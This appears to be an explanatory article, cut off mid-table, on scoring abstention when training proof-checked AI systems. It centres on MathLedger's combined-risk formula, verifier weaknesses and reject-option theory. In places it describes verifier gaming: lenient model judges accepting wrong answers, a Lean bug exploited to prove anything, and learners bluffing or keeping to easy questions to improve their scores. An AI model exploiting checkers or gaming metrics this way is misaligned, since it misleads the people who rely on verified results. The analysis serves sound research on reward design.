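# Counting abstention as failure when training a verified-reasoning system

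## A system that must prove its answer or abstain

In a verified-reasoning system, a separate checker, called a verifier, must accept a model's reasoning before the model's conclusion counts. The verifier may be a proof-checking program, a set of software tests or another model. Each attempt ends in a pass if the verifier accepts the reasoning, a failure if the verifier rejects it, or an abstention if the attempt stops with no claim accepted or rejected, perhaps because time ran out or the system declined to answer.

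Developers also use these outcomes to train the system, which requires scoring each one. A pass deserves a good score. Abstention is harder to score because a system that stops when it cannot prove an answer has done what its designers asked but has left the user without one. Some training schemes count abstentions as failures and train the system to reduce the combined share of both. Whether that does harm depends a good deal on what the verifier can guarantee.

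### What a verifier establishes

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts verifiers by what they compare a response with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer. An execution-based checker runs the response, which may be a proof written in Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable mathematics, or a program that must pass a test suite. A model-based verifier is a language model that reads and judges the response.

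A verifier is sound if it never accepts wrong reasoning. Accepting wrong reasoning is a false acceptance. Soundness doesn't limit how often a verifier rejects correct reasoning, so a useless verifier that rejects everything still counts as sound.

Lean comes closest to the ideal. Its core program, the kernel, checks that a proof follows from the stated definitions and axioms. But according to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish only that a statement has a proof, not that it is the statement its author intended. If someone mistranslates a problem into Lean, the kernel will still accept a valid proof of the mistranslated statement.

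The kernel is also software, so it can be unsound. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) describes a July 2026 fix for a bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light after Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that exploited it. The developers pushed the fix an hour after receiving the report. Such episodes are rare enough that Lean's soundness is a reasonable working assumption, provided that somebody has checked the statement.

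Tests give a weaker guarantee than proofs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats passing all the public unit tests for a coding problem as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of programming exercises, accepted 15.3% of model-written samples that a larger test set rejected. On inspection, only about half of those samples were wrong, so the larger test set had also rejected correct programs.

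Language models used as judges are even less strict. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, a rule-based answer checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon. A reckless attempt that Lean would reject may therefore well get past a judge.

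### Training on the verdicts

In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and training shifts its policy towards behaviour that earned more reward. The policy is the model's rule for choosing what to attempt and how. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a verifier instead of human ratings to set the reward, which usually has two values. For software repair, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the standard form as 1 if the final patch passes the verifier and 0 otherwise. A run that ends with no patch therefore receives the same reward as one whose patch breaks the program.

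A common way to use such rewards is group-relative training, or GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several responses to the same question, and each response receives an advantage, which sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from it. The advantage is the response's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

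Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1.

The subtraction turns an abstention's reward of 0 into a negative advantage once another response to the same question has passed. An honest "I could not prove this" is then pushed down exactly as much as a bad proof. If nothing in the group passes, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about whether abstaining is better than failing. Such groups are common enough that the training procedure in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) sets them aside and waits until it has collected enough samples with a nonzero advantage.

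### MathLedger's definitions

Most training schemes merge abstention with failure implicitly, by covering both with an "otherwise" case. MathLedger, a project by Ismail Ahmad Abdullah, merges them explicitly in a formula. *MathLedger* (Abdullah, 2026), a paper dated 6 January, proposes a system that must either get its reasoning past a verifier or explicitly abstain. Accepted proofs go into a ledger, an append-only record protected against tampering by cryptographic hashes. The verifier's outcomes then drive changes to the policy, a process that Abdullah calls Reflexive Formal Learning. *MathLedger Field Manual* (Abdullah, 2026), a much longer set of notes dated five days earlier, explains the reasoning behind the design.

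In the manual, Abdullah insists on soundness but not on completeness, the ability to prove every true statement. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out completeness for rich mathematical theories anyway, so there will always be true statements that the system cannot prove. Abdullah's rule for these cases is that "it is better to abstain than to accept a false proof."

The policy in this design guides a search. It ranks the possible next steps of a proof (apply this rule, try that lemma), and the search expands the promising ones. The search stops when a finished proof passes the verifier or when the budget of time and memory runs out, in which case the system marks the attempt as an abstention. Each attempted proof or abstention is an event, written $e$, and the verifier assigns it an outcome:

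$$V(e) \in \{1, 0, \bot\}$$

Here 1 is a pass, 0 a failure and ⊥ an abstention. Abdullah then defines what he calls the epistemic risk of a policy π:

$$J(\pi) = \Pr[V(e) \neq 1] = \Pr[V(e) = 0] + \Pr[V(e) = \bot]$$

The second equality expands the first and shows why "combined risk" is the plainer name. If a policy produces 100 events, of which 60 are passes, 10 are failures and 30 are abstentions, the estimate of J is (10 + 30)/100 = 0.4, with each failure and each abstention counting equally.

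The policy changes after each event according to this rule:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t \oplus \eta_t \cdot \Phi(V(e_t), \pi_t)$$

The new policy is the old policy plus an adjustment. The step size $\eta_t$ controls how large the adjustment is, and ⊕ stands for whatever operation applies it to the policy. The function Φ determines the adjustment's direction, which makes it the most important part of the update, but Abdullah leaves it unspecified. The paper gives only the inputs of Φ (an outcome and the current policy), its output (an adjustment), and one sentence of intuition, which says that policies that cause fewer failures and abstentions should become more likely.

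The gap matters because Φ takes the outcome as 1, 0 or ⊥, before failure and abstention are merged. The update rule as printed would allow a programmer to write a Φ that reacts sharply to a failure and mildly to an abstention. But J, the quantity that the updates are supposed to reduce, merges the two, so a programmer who built Φ faithfully to reduce J would have no reason to treat them differently.

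The manual gives a few hints about what Φ might do. In its worked example, a proof of a simple law of logic passes, and the update slightly raises the scores of the proof steps that led there and slightly lowers the scores of steps that the search tried without success. Abdullah keeps the ordinary training of a model's internal weights separate from changes to the policy. The manual's formula for that training multiplies each event's contribution by 1 if it passed and by 0 if it did not, so it too treats failures and abstentions alike, by ignoring both. This is gentler than penalizing them, since an ignored abstention discourages nothing directly.

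Abdullah knows that the count is crude. Section 19.3 of the manual separates several kinds of abstention, from a verifier that times out to a planner that never tries a class of questions, but notes that the numerical version of the outcome treats all non-verified events as "bad". He adds that later refinements can separate the categories more finely. Critics of J should therefore treat the merged count as a provisional simplification.

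Other passages fit J less well. At one point in the manual, Abdullah describes epistemic risk as "false positives and unnecessary abstentions". But J counts every abstention, including unavoidable ones, and a false acceptance lowers J because the verifier returned a 1. He goes further in the paper, writing that the system is rewarded for abstaining when it does not know, which is hard to reconcile with a risk that rises with every abstention.

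MathLedger does at least record rejected attempts and abstentions under separate labels, in an audit trail outside the ledger of accepted proofs. Anyone who wanted to compute a separate rate for each would have the data.

It is also unclear whether repeated updates would reduce J. In the paper, Abdullah splits Φ into its average effect and random noise, and shows that with bounded adjustments and suitably shrinking steps the rule has the form of a stochastic approximation, a family of noisy step-by-step methods that includes much of machine learning. He acknowledges that this form does not guarantee convergence, which would need additional stability assumptions that he does not claim. The manual sketches an argument that the expected risk falls at each step by some amount $Y_t$, apart from noise, but nobody can check whether $Y_t$ is positive without a definition of Φ.

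### What the project has run

Abdullah's experiments so far, which he calls Phase I, involve no real proof checking. A synthetic stand-in replaces the verifier, the data come from an artificial test harness, and he leaves the connection to Lean for a second phase. He only observed the verifier's results during these runs and did not use them to block anything. He presents the work as a test of measurement and record-keeping tools, and makes no claim about capability or convergence.

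The manual describes a planned experiment in which the system works through propositional logic, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", for around 1,000 cycles with learning off and the same number with learning on, with Lean disabled throughout. The experiment compares the two abstention rates after a warm-up period, and a lower rate with learning on counts as improvement. Abdullah gives no results there. The abstention rate would fall by the same amount whether the system replaced abstentions with proofs, which would be good, or with rejected attempts, which would be bad.

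CAL-EXP-3, the experiment with a reported outcome, compared runs with the learning rate set to 0, which kept the policy fixed, against runs with the rate set to 0.1, under otherwise identical conditions. The two documents give different impressions of the result. In the manual, Abdullah reports a higher average probability of success with learning on, replicated in three pairs of runs, and calls this a "replicated uplift measurement". He gives no effect size there and refers readers to a separate evidence packet. In the paper, five days later, he writes that success rates in both conditions oscillated around the decision threshold, that he claims no "convergence or uplift", and that "all runs failed the variance gate", a preset limit on how noisy the results may be.

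Labelling may explain some of this conflict. The manual attributes the variance failures to two follow-up experiments, CAL-EXP-4 and CAL-EXP-5, and the paper's "all runs" might refer to those. Even so, the manual reports an uplift from CAL-EXP-3 and the paper does not claim one. The paper is safer to rely on because it is later and more cautious. Even in the manual, Abdullah says that the experiment validates the measurements and not the learning rule.

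The public software is even more limited. MathLedger's *Version v0.2.14* (2026), a release page dated 7 January, lists the learning loop as not active and states that claims submitted for formal proof always end in abstention because the release contains no proof checker. According to MathLedger's guide to its online demo, the software can still check single sums. It verifies 2 + 2 = 4, refutes 2 + 2 = 5, and abstains on the true claim that the square root of 2 is irrational, which Lean could confirm. The guide describes abstention as the correct output when the system cannot establish a claim and says it "is not a failure", although J would count it as one.

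MathLedger therefore raises the question but does not test it. The two arms of CAL-EXP-3 differed in whether learning was on, and neither scored abstentions separately from failures. Even a large, clean gain would not have shown the effect of counting abstentions as failures.

That effect raises two opposing worries. The first is that the system will make needless attempts. Suppose it has a 2% chance of proving a theorem. Abstaining is certain to count against it, whereas a hastily assembled proof has a 2% chance of not doing so. Judged by J alone, the system should always try, however poor the odds. If the verifier is Lean, this may mostly waste computing time, but a lenient judge will accept some of the bad proofs.

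The other worry is needless refusals. A long, serious attempt that fails earns no more than giving up at once, so even a small penalty for time or computing can make giving up the better choice on any hard question. If the policy also has some say over which questions it takes on, and a skipped question produces no event, it can lower J by keeping to easy theorems. Its record will then improve while the range of things it can prove shrinks.

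## What counts as abstention and what counts as failure

Counting needless attempts or needless refusals first requires a definition of refusal. In MathLedger, the symbols ⊥ and 0 each cover events that have little in common.

### Three things called abstention

In the manual, Abdullah distinguishes three kinds of abstention. In a verifier-level abstention, the proof tools run out of time or cannot construct a proof within their budget. In a system-level abstention, the proof passes, but a later security or record-keeping check fails and the system withholds the result. In a policy-level abstention, the planner, which directs the search, has learned that some class of questions is risky and avoids it.

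Only a policy-level abstention is a choice not to try. Scoring it as a failure penalizes declining, which is how a merged score pushes a system into hopeless attempts. A verifier-level abstention is an attempt that didn't work out, so "unsuccessful" is a fair description of the attempt, whether or not the claim is true. Scoring a withheld result as a failure makes less sense, because the policy found an acceptable proof and would be penalized for a fault elsewhere.

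It can be hard to tell whether a system ran out of budget or declined to answer. A policy that controls the search can use up its whole budget on hopeless branches, and the attempt will be logged as an ordinary timeout.

J is a share of events, so it also matters which of these abstentions produce one. The manual gives two answers. The prose counts every abstention, including a search that exhausts its resources. In the pseudocode that follows, the planner records an event only after it has reached a goal or assembled a candidate proof and run the verifier. By the pseudocode, most abstentions leave no trace:

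| What happened | Did the policy choose not to try? | What it shows about the claim | Event in the pseudocode? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search ends with no candidate proof | No | Nothing | No |
| The verifier runs out of time on a candidate | No | Nothing | Yes, as an abstention |
| The system withholds a proof that passed | No | The verifier accepted a proof of it | Yes, apparently as a pass |
| The policy skips the question | Yes | Nothing | No |

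Suppose a system faces 100 questions and produces at most one candidate proof for each. It skips 30 questions, runs out of search budget on 40, and sends 30 candidates to the verifier, which passes 20 and rejects 10. Under the pseudocode, there are 30 events and J is 10/30, or 0.33. If exhausted searches also count, there are 70 events and J is 50/70, or 0.71. If skipped questions count too, J is 80/100, or 0.80. The system's behavior is the same in all three cases. The objection that J penalizes abstention therefore applies most strongly to the prose version and barely to the pseudocode, which counts no abstentions except timeouts on candidate proofs.

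### Timeouts

A timeout shows that the budget was too small for this proof on this machine, not that the proof was wrong. In *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) gave Lean 60 seconds per proof during training. When they rechecked timed-out proofs with a larger budget, 58.1% of those that Lean could now resolve were valid, so counting them all as failures would have been wrong more often than right. The damage is limited because timeouts made up only 3.6% of the candidates in one set of their training samples, but a prover working on harder theorems could run into many more. They left timeouts out of their benchmark of valid and invalid proofs.

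MathLedger, by contrast, makes abstention permanent. According to the demo guide, a claim that ended in abstention can never be upgraded, even if someone later adds a verifier that could settle it. The user has to submit it again as a new claim. This protects the audit trail from later tampering, but "abstained" in that trail describes only the tools available at the time.

Penalizing timeouts can still be reasonable. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained a prover with Lean time limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds. The 5-second limit gave the worst results because even fairly simple proofs exceeded it. The 15-second limit gave the best overall balance, and limits of 10 to 15 seconds sometimes beat 30. Kim and Yun attribute this to training favoring short proofs when complicated ones are discarded, though they did not test this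 explanation separately. Someone who wants short proofs may reasonably penalize slow ones, as long as nobody treats the penalty as evidence that the proofs were wrong.

Developers have no common rule for classifying timeouts. The system in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), which writes verified programs, reports a timeout to the agent as a failure to verify, not as an error. The theorem prover in *h1* (2026) restarts Lean and sends the model a timeout message if the timeout happens while the model is working, but rejects the proof if it happens during final validation. The most accurate label for a timeout would probably record both that the learner's attempt was unsuccessful and that the claim received no verdict.

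### Rejected, refuted, unreadable, unchecked

Abdullah describes the outcome 0 as "fail" in one part of the manual and as "refuted" in another, but the two are different. Refuting a claim means showing that it is false, with a counterexample or a proof of its negation. Rejecting a proof means finding that the argument doesn't establish the claim. A student who botches a proof of Pythagoras' theorem has failed to prove it but hasn't refuted it.

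When Lean rejects a proof, that doesn't settle whether the claim is true. A faulty proof of a true theorem therefore counts as a failed attempt, and a developer who recorded its score of 0 as "this statement is false" would add errors to the training set.

Some rejected proofs are also better than others, because the steps before the first error may be sound. Lean can locate that error, and Kim and Yun used this to set two penalties within a rejected proof, 0.05 for sound steps before the error and 0.1 for everything from the error onwards. When they made the two penalties equal, three of their four test results fell and one rose, all by a percentage point or less, which is weak evidence that the distinction helps.

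Placeholders are harder to classify. Lean and Isabelle, another proof assistant, let an author write "sorry" where part of a proof is missing. A model that does this has openly abstained on one step but still submitted the result as a proof. *Isabelle Pool Server* (Ren and Li, 2026) describes a verification service that reports separately whether any command failed, whether a proof is still open, whether it uses "sorry", and whether time ran out. Ren and Li damaged the proofs of 200 theorems in three ways: with a placeholder, a missing last step or a reference to a fact that doesn't exist. The flags caught every resulting failure. It is therefore technically feasible to keep these outcomes separate, so merging them is a design choice.

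None of those flags shows that the model proved the statement it was asked to prove. A correct proof of the wrong theorem needs its own label, or at least a decision about how to count it. Milikic and colleagues count it as invalid.

Formatting errors are a separate case because the model may have reasoned well but written its answer in a form that the software cannot read. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), which studies a Lean prover, counts unreadable outputs as unsuccessful but retries after temporary infrastructure failures. This distinction seems right because the model produced the unreadable text, and training can teach it to format its answers correctly. However, the penalty does not indicate whether the mathematics was sound.

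If the verifier crashes, by contrast, the check has produced no measurement, so it is sensible to repeat it or discard the event. After a lost connection, the prover in *h1* repeats the same Lean command without generating a new model response. *MintAct* (2026), on training an agent to operate computer software, calls the low rewards that follow an environment failure false negatives and removes the affected attempts from both the group statistics and the training loss. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes logging a reason for every unsuccessful attempt and dropping attempts that failed because the environment collapsed. If more than half of a group remains, the developers duplicate valid attempts to restore its size. Otherwise they discard the group.

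Someone still has to decide whether the agent or the server caused a crash, which is hard when the agent runs its own code and can bring down the server. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Explore More, Drift Less* while training an agent on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. If the agent wrote an infinite loop and timed out, they scored the attempt as 0, like any wrong answer. If the server software reported the fault as its own, they removed the attempt before computing the group's mean, so that it couldn't distort the other attempts' scores. Before they built this fault handling, otherwise similar runs levelled off near 47 on the benchmark's completion measure. Comparable runs later reached 73 to 74.

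That is a large gap, but the new layer also made the environment more reliable, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling crashes. Pu and colleagues did not log how many attempts they removed, and they acknowledge that they assign blame using a heuristic. If the heuristic misses a failure that the agent caused, the remaining group looks better than it should.

For software repair, the same team scored a wrong patch as 0 and gave −0.2 to a crash, a timeout, a patch that would not apply, or no patch. This does separate failure from abstention, but an agent that declines to write a patch scores worse than one that writes a wrong patch, which is the opposite of what a proof-or-abstain system needs.

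### Viva La Vida: ten errors stored as rejections

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) gives the clearest case of a missing judgement being mistaken for a rejection. It describes a team of language-model agents built to work on an open problem about communication. Alice must get a message to Bob by exchanging bits with him while an adversary erases some of the bits. Mathematicians know a code that survives the erasure of up to 3/5 of the communication, and know that no code of this kind survives 2/3. The problem is to find the exact limit. No proof assistant was available to check the agents' answers, so other language models had to check them.

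A coordinator first decided whether an attempt was presented as complete. If it was, three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) reviewed it, and all three had to approve. If a reviewer's API call failed, or the reviewer ran out of turns or returned something unreadable, the system stored "approved: false", the same value it stored when a reviewer found a mistake.

Three runs took a total of 186 hours and cost $5,694. Twelve attempts reached the reviewers, and none won unanimous approval. Of the 36 reviews, 10 contained no judgement. All 10 came from Claude, which produced no readable output in eight cases and hit API errors in the other two. Each was in a different verification event, so unanimous approval was impossible in 10 of the 12 events, regardless of the proof's quality. The runs finished normally, and nothing alerted the operators.

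In one case, the Gemini-based prover gave the limit as exactly 3/5. The Gemini and GPT reviewers read the argument and rejected it, while the call to Claude failed. The log recorded the same value for all three reviewers, so anyone reading it would have seen a unanimous rejection.

It is less clear that the errors changed any result. Xu and colleagues report that only Gemini ever approved anything, and that all the unreadable or missing reviews came from Claude. GPT must therefore have given a real judgement in all 12 events and withheld approval every time. Under the unanimity rule, every attempt would have failed even with a working Claude. But because the record merged errors with rejections, the operators could not tell from the approval count that the review process was broken and would have rejected even a correct proof in those 10 events.

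The cautious rule was partly justified. In three events, Gemini approved an attempt that supposedly settled the problem at 2/3, and GPT rejected it. With Gemini as the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution each time. Xu and colleagues agree that an infrastructure failure should not let an unchecked proof through. They suggest storing abstention and rejection as separate values and raising an error at once when any reviewer abstains. The system can then keep refusing the proof without recording it as refuted.

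The records also lost meaning because the system extracted short results, or lemmas, from reviews as well as proofs and stored them for later use. Of the 93 lemmas it added, 24 came from reviews of attempts that had not been approved. Some were steps in an argument against a proof, but the system stored them as standalone facts. It stored one correction of a proof's arithmetic as a "result" that later agents could look up. Of 1,469 answers the provers received from the library, 174 cited at least one lemma of this kind.

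All this merging happened in the verifier's records. Xu and colleagues did not train a model on the verdicts, so the case cannot show that a merged reward changes behaviour. Such a reward would have scored every attempt 0, leaving group-relative training with nothing to learn from.

The evidence is also limited to three runs on one problem, and the researchers say that 12 verification events are too few for a meaningful confidence interval. They suspect that the software had trouble parsing Claude's long reasoning but have not confirmed it. No expert judged the three attempts that Gemini approved. The lemma counts show where material came from and where it went, but showing harm would require a further experiment.

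### When the question is the problem

Sometimes the difficulty lies in the question rather than in the attempt or the checking. The standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. A search for a proof or a refutation from those axioms will exhaust any budget, and its record will look the same as if the search had stopped a minute too early on an easy theorem. *VeriLogic* (2026) distinguishes an exhausted budget from the answer "Unknown" for much this reason. The system could instead prove that the axioms leave the matter open, but that is a different theorem. Abstention is the best available outcome on the original question, but J counts it against the system whenever the log includes the exhausted search as an event. The log would include it under the manual's prose but not under its pseudocode.

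The case for abstention is even stronger when information is missing. If a train leaves at noon at 80 kilometres an hour, nobody can say when it arrives without knowing the distance, so the right response is to ask for the distance. A proof checker gives little protection here, because a model can invent a distance while translating the question into Lean and then produce a valid calculation.

A system therefore has to judge both whether the question has an answer and whether its own answer is right. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether one measure could be used for both judgments. Wagner gave five language models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and sorted the questions into three groups: answerable ones that the model got right, answerable ones that it got wrong, and unanswerable ones. Wagner then compared the model's confidence, taken from the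 probabilities of the words it produced, with a simple classifier trained to predict answerability from the model's internal activity.

On Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, average confidence on a standardized scale was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Confidence was therefore much higher for correct answers, but it barely separated wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The answerability scores for the same three groups were 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90, so they distinguished unanswerable questions from the rest but were nearly the same for correct and wrong answers. The other four models showed much the same pattern.

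Some of this success probably came from superficial differences between the questions. The unanswerable questions came from different sources than the answerable ones and used different words, and a classifier given only the words did nearly as well. Wagner therefore repeated the test on real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on false assumptions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the internal classifier scored between 0.69 and 0.73, down from at least 0.97. A classifier trained on the models' confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.58.

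Wagner concludes that neither confidence nor answerability is enough alone. The separation between the three groups supports this conclusion better than the test of abstention rules does. In that test, a model could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and give at most half of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given. On Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold on confidence alone met both limits but kept only 5 of 16 correct answers. A threshold on answerability kept 7, and requiring both kept 12. But on Qwen2.5-7B, each single threshold met the limits and the combined rule did not. With so few questions, a couple of answers can decide such a comparison. All five models are also small by current standards.

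A further experiment suggests why simply telling a model to be careful may not help. When Wagner instructed Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions instead of answering, it challenged 74% of the questions that contained one and 57% of those that didn't. When the internal classifier decided which questions should receive the instruction, those figures fell to 42% and 14%.

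## What the combined risk hides and what it favours

Suppose two policies are each given 100 theorems and prove 60 of them. Policy A submits a bad proof for each of the other 40, and the verifier rejects them all. Policy B abstains on the same 40. Both have a combined risk, J, of 0.4, so a developer who looks only at J cannot tell them apart.

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a mathematical study of building reliable systems from unreliable parts, uses two numbers where J uses one. Coverage is the probability that a system commits to an answer, and reliability is the probability that a committed answer is correct. Aksu keeps them separate because a system can become more reliable by refusing hard questions.

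The same distinction works for attempted proofs if the verifier's verdict stands in for correctness. Policy A then has a coverage of 1 and a reliability of 0.6, while policy B has a coverage of 0.6 and a reliability of 1. The pass rate is the product of the two, so

$$J = 1 - \text{coverage} \times \text{reliability}$$

A policy that attempts 80 of the theorems and proves 60 has a coverage of 0.8 and a reliability of 0.75, so its J is again 0.4.

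This is easy to fix in a published report by printing the abstention rate beside J. Subtracting it from J gives the failure rate, so the reader has all three shares, but a learner trained on J alone doesn't get the abstention rate.

What such a learner does get is a reason to pass as often as possible. Every event that isn't a failure or an abstention is a pass, so

$$J(\pi) = 1 - \Pr[V(e) = 1]$$

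and minimising J is the same as maximising the pass rate. The usual two-outcome reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for anything else, has an average of exactly 1 − J. For all its unusual vocabulary, MathLedger therefore has the same objective as most reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

J favours attempting over abstaining because some attempts pass. Replacing an abstention with an attempt that is certain to fail leaves J unchanged, so J doesn't favour failing over abstaining.

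### The answering threshold

How good must the odds be before an attempt is worthwhile? Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt at a particular question. Suppose that a pass costs nothing, a failure costs f and an abstention costs a. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)f. Attempting is better than abstaining when

$$(1-p)f < a, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{a}{f}$$

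The system should attempt a question only if its chance of passing exceeds the answering threshold, 1 − a/f, where a is the penalty for an abstention and f is the penalty for a failure. If f is 1 and a is 0.2, the threshold is 80%. If the penalty for a failure is twice that for an abstention, the threshold is 50%.

J penalises failure and abstention equally, so the threshold for attempting a theorem is zero. Under J, even a theorem with a 2% chance of success is worth attempting.

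If an abstention is penalised more than a failure, the threshold falls below zero, and the system should submit even a proof that is certain to fail. Pu and colleagues scored software repair this way, giving 0 for a wrong patch and −0.2 for no patch.

Developers usually write rewards instead of costs. Let a pass earn 1, an abstention 0 and a failure −λ. The expected reward for attempting is p − λ(1 − p), which is positive when

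$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is the same rule in different units. Measured as a shortfall from a pass, an abstention loses 1 and a failure loses 1 + λ. Substituting these into 1 − a/f gives a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 4 at 80% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, as it is under J. Even a small penalty, anything above about 0.0204, changes the decision on the 2% theorem and makes abstaining the better choice.

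The rule comes from pattern recognition, where a character-reading machine might do better to reject a smudged digit than to guess. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimum rejection rule and relates the probability of error to the probability of rejection. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of Chow's rule, which is to reject whenever the expected loss from answering is at least the penalty for rejecting.

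*Audit-of-Understanding* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule to mathematical reasoning by language models. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a penalty from 0 to 1 to abstaining. The model should abstain when the probability of its best answer is no higher than 1 minus the penalty for abstaining. J corresponds to an abstention penalty of 1, which makes abstaining worth considering only when the chance of success is zero.

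Chow's rule does not require precise probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, a classifier only has to determine whether a label's probability exceeds 0.8. Whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. With a threshold of zero, the system should attempt the theorem whether its chance of success is 2% or 90%. It therefore gains nothing from learning to tell the two apart, which is odd when part of its purpose is to recognise what it cannot prove.

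One advantage of a zero threshold is that bad estimates of p cannot change whether the system attempts a question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probability estimates are wrong. With a threshold of 80%, a prover that puts its chance of success at 90% when the true figure is 60% will attempt a question it should decline. Under J, it would attempt the question whichever estimate it used.

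The comparison with Chow's classifiers is inexact for two reasons. First, when a classifier chooses between two labels, its better guess is right at least half the time, so a threshold below 50% never affects its decision. A prover's chance of success can be 2% or far less, and a threshold of zero matters most when the chance is that low. Second, a classifier's error is a wrong answer that somebody receives, whereas a failure in J is a wrong proof that the verifier has rejected (p is the chance of acceptance, which includes any false acceptances).

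### Four premises

The argument that J pushes a system into hopeless attempts needs all of the following:

1. The system can decline a question, and the log counts the refusal as an event.
2. The learner minimises J.
3. The verifier has some chance of accepting an attempt.
4. Attempts are free.

Given these, the best policy is to attempt everything. Attempts are never entirely free, of course, but the other premises can fail too.

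For MathLedger, the first premise holds under the manual's prose but not under its pseudocode, which logs no event for a skipped question. The system must also have a real choice between answering and abstaining. MathLedger's planner would have this choice mainly at the end of a search, when it could either submit a doubtful candidate or stop. A language model that writes whole proofs has this choice on every question, because it can always write something.

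No learner minimises J perfectly, because training takes small, noisy steps. Attempting a question instead of abstaining gains only p, so the pull towards attempting is weakest on the questions where an attempt is least likely to succeed. If an attempt at a theorem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing, training may never produce the pass that would favour attempting over abstaining.

Group-relative training partly offsets this by magnifying rare successes. Suppose one response in a group of eight passes. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the pass receives an advantage of about 2.65 and every other response, including any abstention, receives about −0.38. If four of the eight had passed, each pass would have received an advantage of 1. A lucky guess, when it occurs, can therefore be reinforced more strongly than a routine success.

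If the verifier is sound and the axioms are consistent, the chance of acceptance is zero for a claim that is false or that the axioms don't settle. J is then the same whether the system attempts a proof or abstains, so it gives the system no incentive to bluff on such a claim or to abstain.

In practice a learner can rarely identify these claims. If one in 100 similar-looking claims is provable, and an attempt at that one would succeed, a system that cannot tell them apart has a 1% chance of success on each. J then favours attempting all 100.

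### MathLedger's statements about abstention

Several of MathLedger's statements about abstention conflict with this arithmetic. Abdullah contrasts his learning rule with "reward-based systems that penalize abstention" and writes that it inverts the usual incentive. He also objects to conventional evaluations partly because they penalize abstention. But J doesn't invert that incentive, because it works like an exam with no negative marking, where a blank and a wrong answer both score nothing.

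He also writes that high abstention with a stable J shows that a policy is "appropriately cautious". But a policy that abstains on everything would fit that description, because its abstention rate is 100% and its J stays at 1. The statement makes more sense as a claim about change. If abstentions rise and J stays the same, the pass rate hasn't changed, so the new abstentions must have replaced failures. A switch from policy A to policy B would be a sign of caution in this sense, but it wouldn't change J, so training on J gives the learner no reason to make it.

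The manual has a similar problem. Abdullah lists "conservative behavior that trades raw success for lower epistemic risk" among the signs of a healthy learner. If success means passing the verifier, no policy can make this trade, because J is 1 minus the success rate and giving up successes raises it. Abdullah seems to be using "epistemic risk" in its everyday sense, the risk of asserting something wrong, which his formula does not measure.

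His claim that the proof-or-abstain rule removes the incentive to bluff is partly right. With a sound verifier, a fluent but invalid proof earns no reward, so the system has no reason to write proofs that merely look convincing. But bluffing can also mean submitting a proof that is unlikely to pass, and the rule doesn't remove the incentive to do that.

Abdullah says this is because a rejection "yields no gradient signal and no partial credit". A gradient signal indicates which way to adjust a model during training. His explanation seems to conflict with a passage in the same chapter, where he lists verified failures among the outcomes that drive policy updates. He may mean the separate training of the model's internal weights, which doesn't use rejected attempts.

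Even on that reading, ignoring rejections doesn't deter bluffing. Suppose a system has a 2% chance of passing on each of 100 theorems. If it bluffs on all of them, training reinforces about two passes and ignores about 98 rejections, whereas if it abstains, training has nothing to reinforce. Training therefore favours bluffing, because a rejection carries no penalty. To discourage bluffing, the score would have to make a rejection worse than an abstention.

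The remaining claim concerns progress. Abdullah divides a run into windows, calculates the abstention rate in each, and fits a straight line through the results. A downward slope counts as "uplift", his word for measurable improvement. Consider a policy whose record changes as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 50% | 50% |
| Failures | 10% | 30% |
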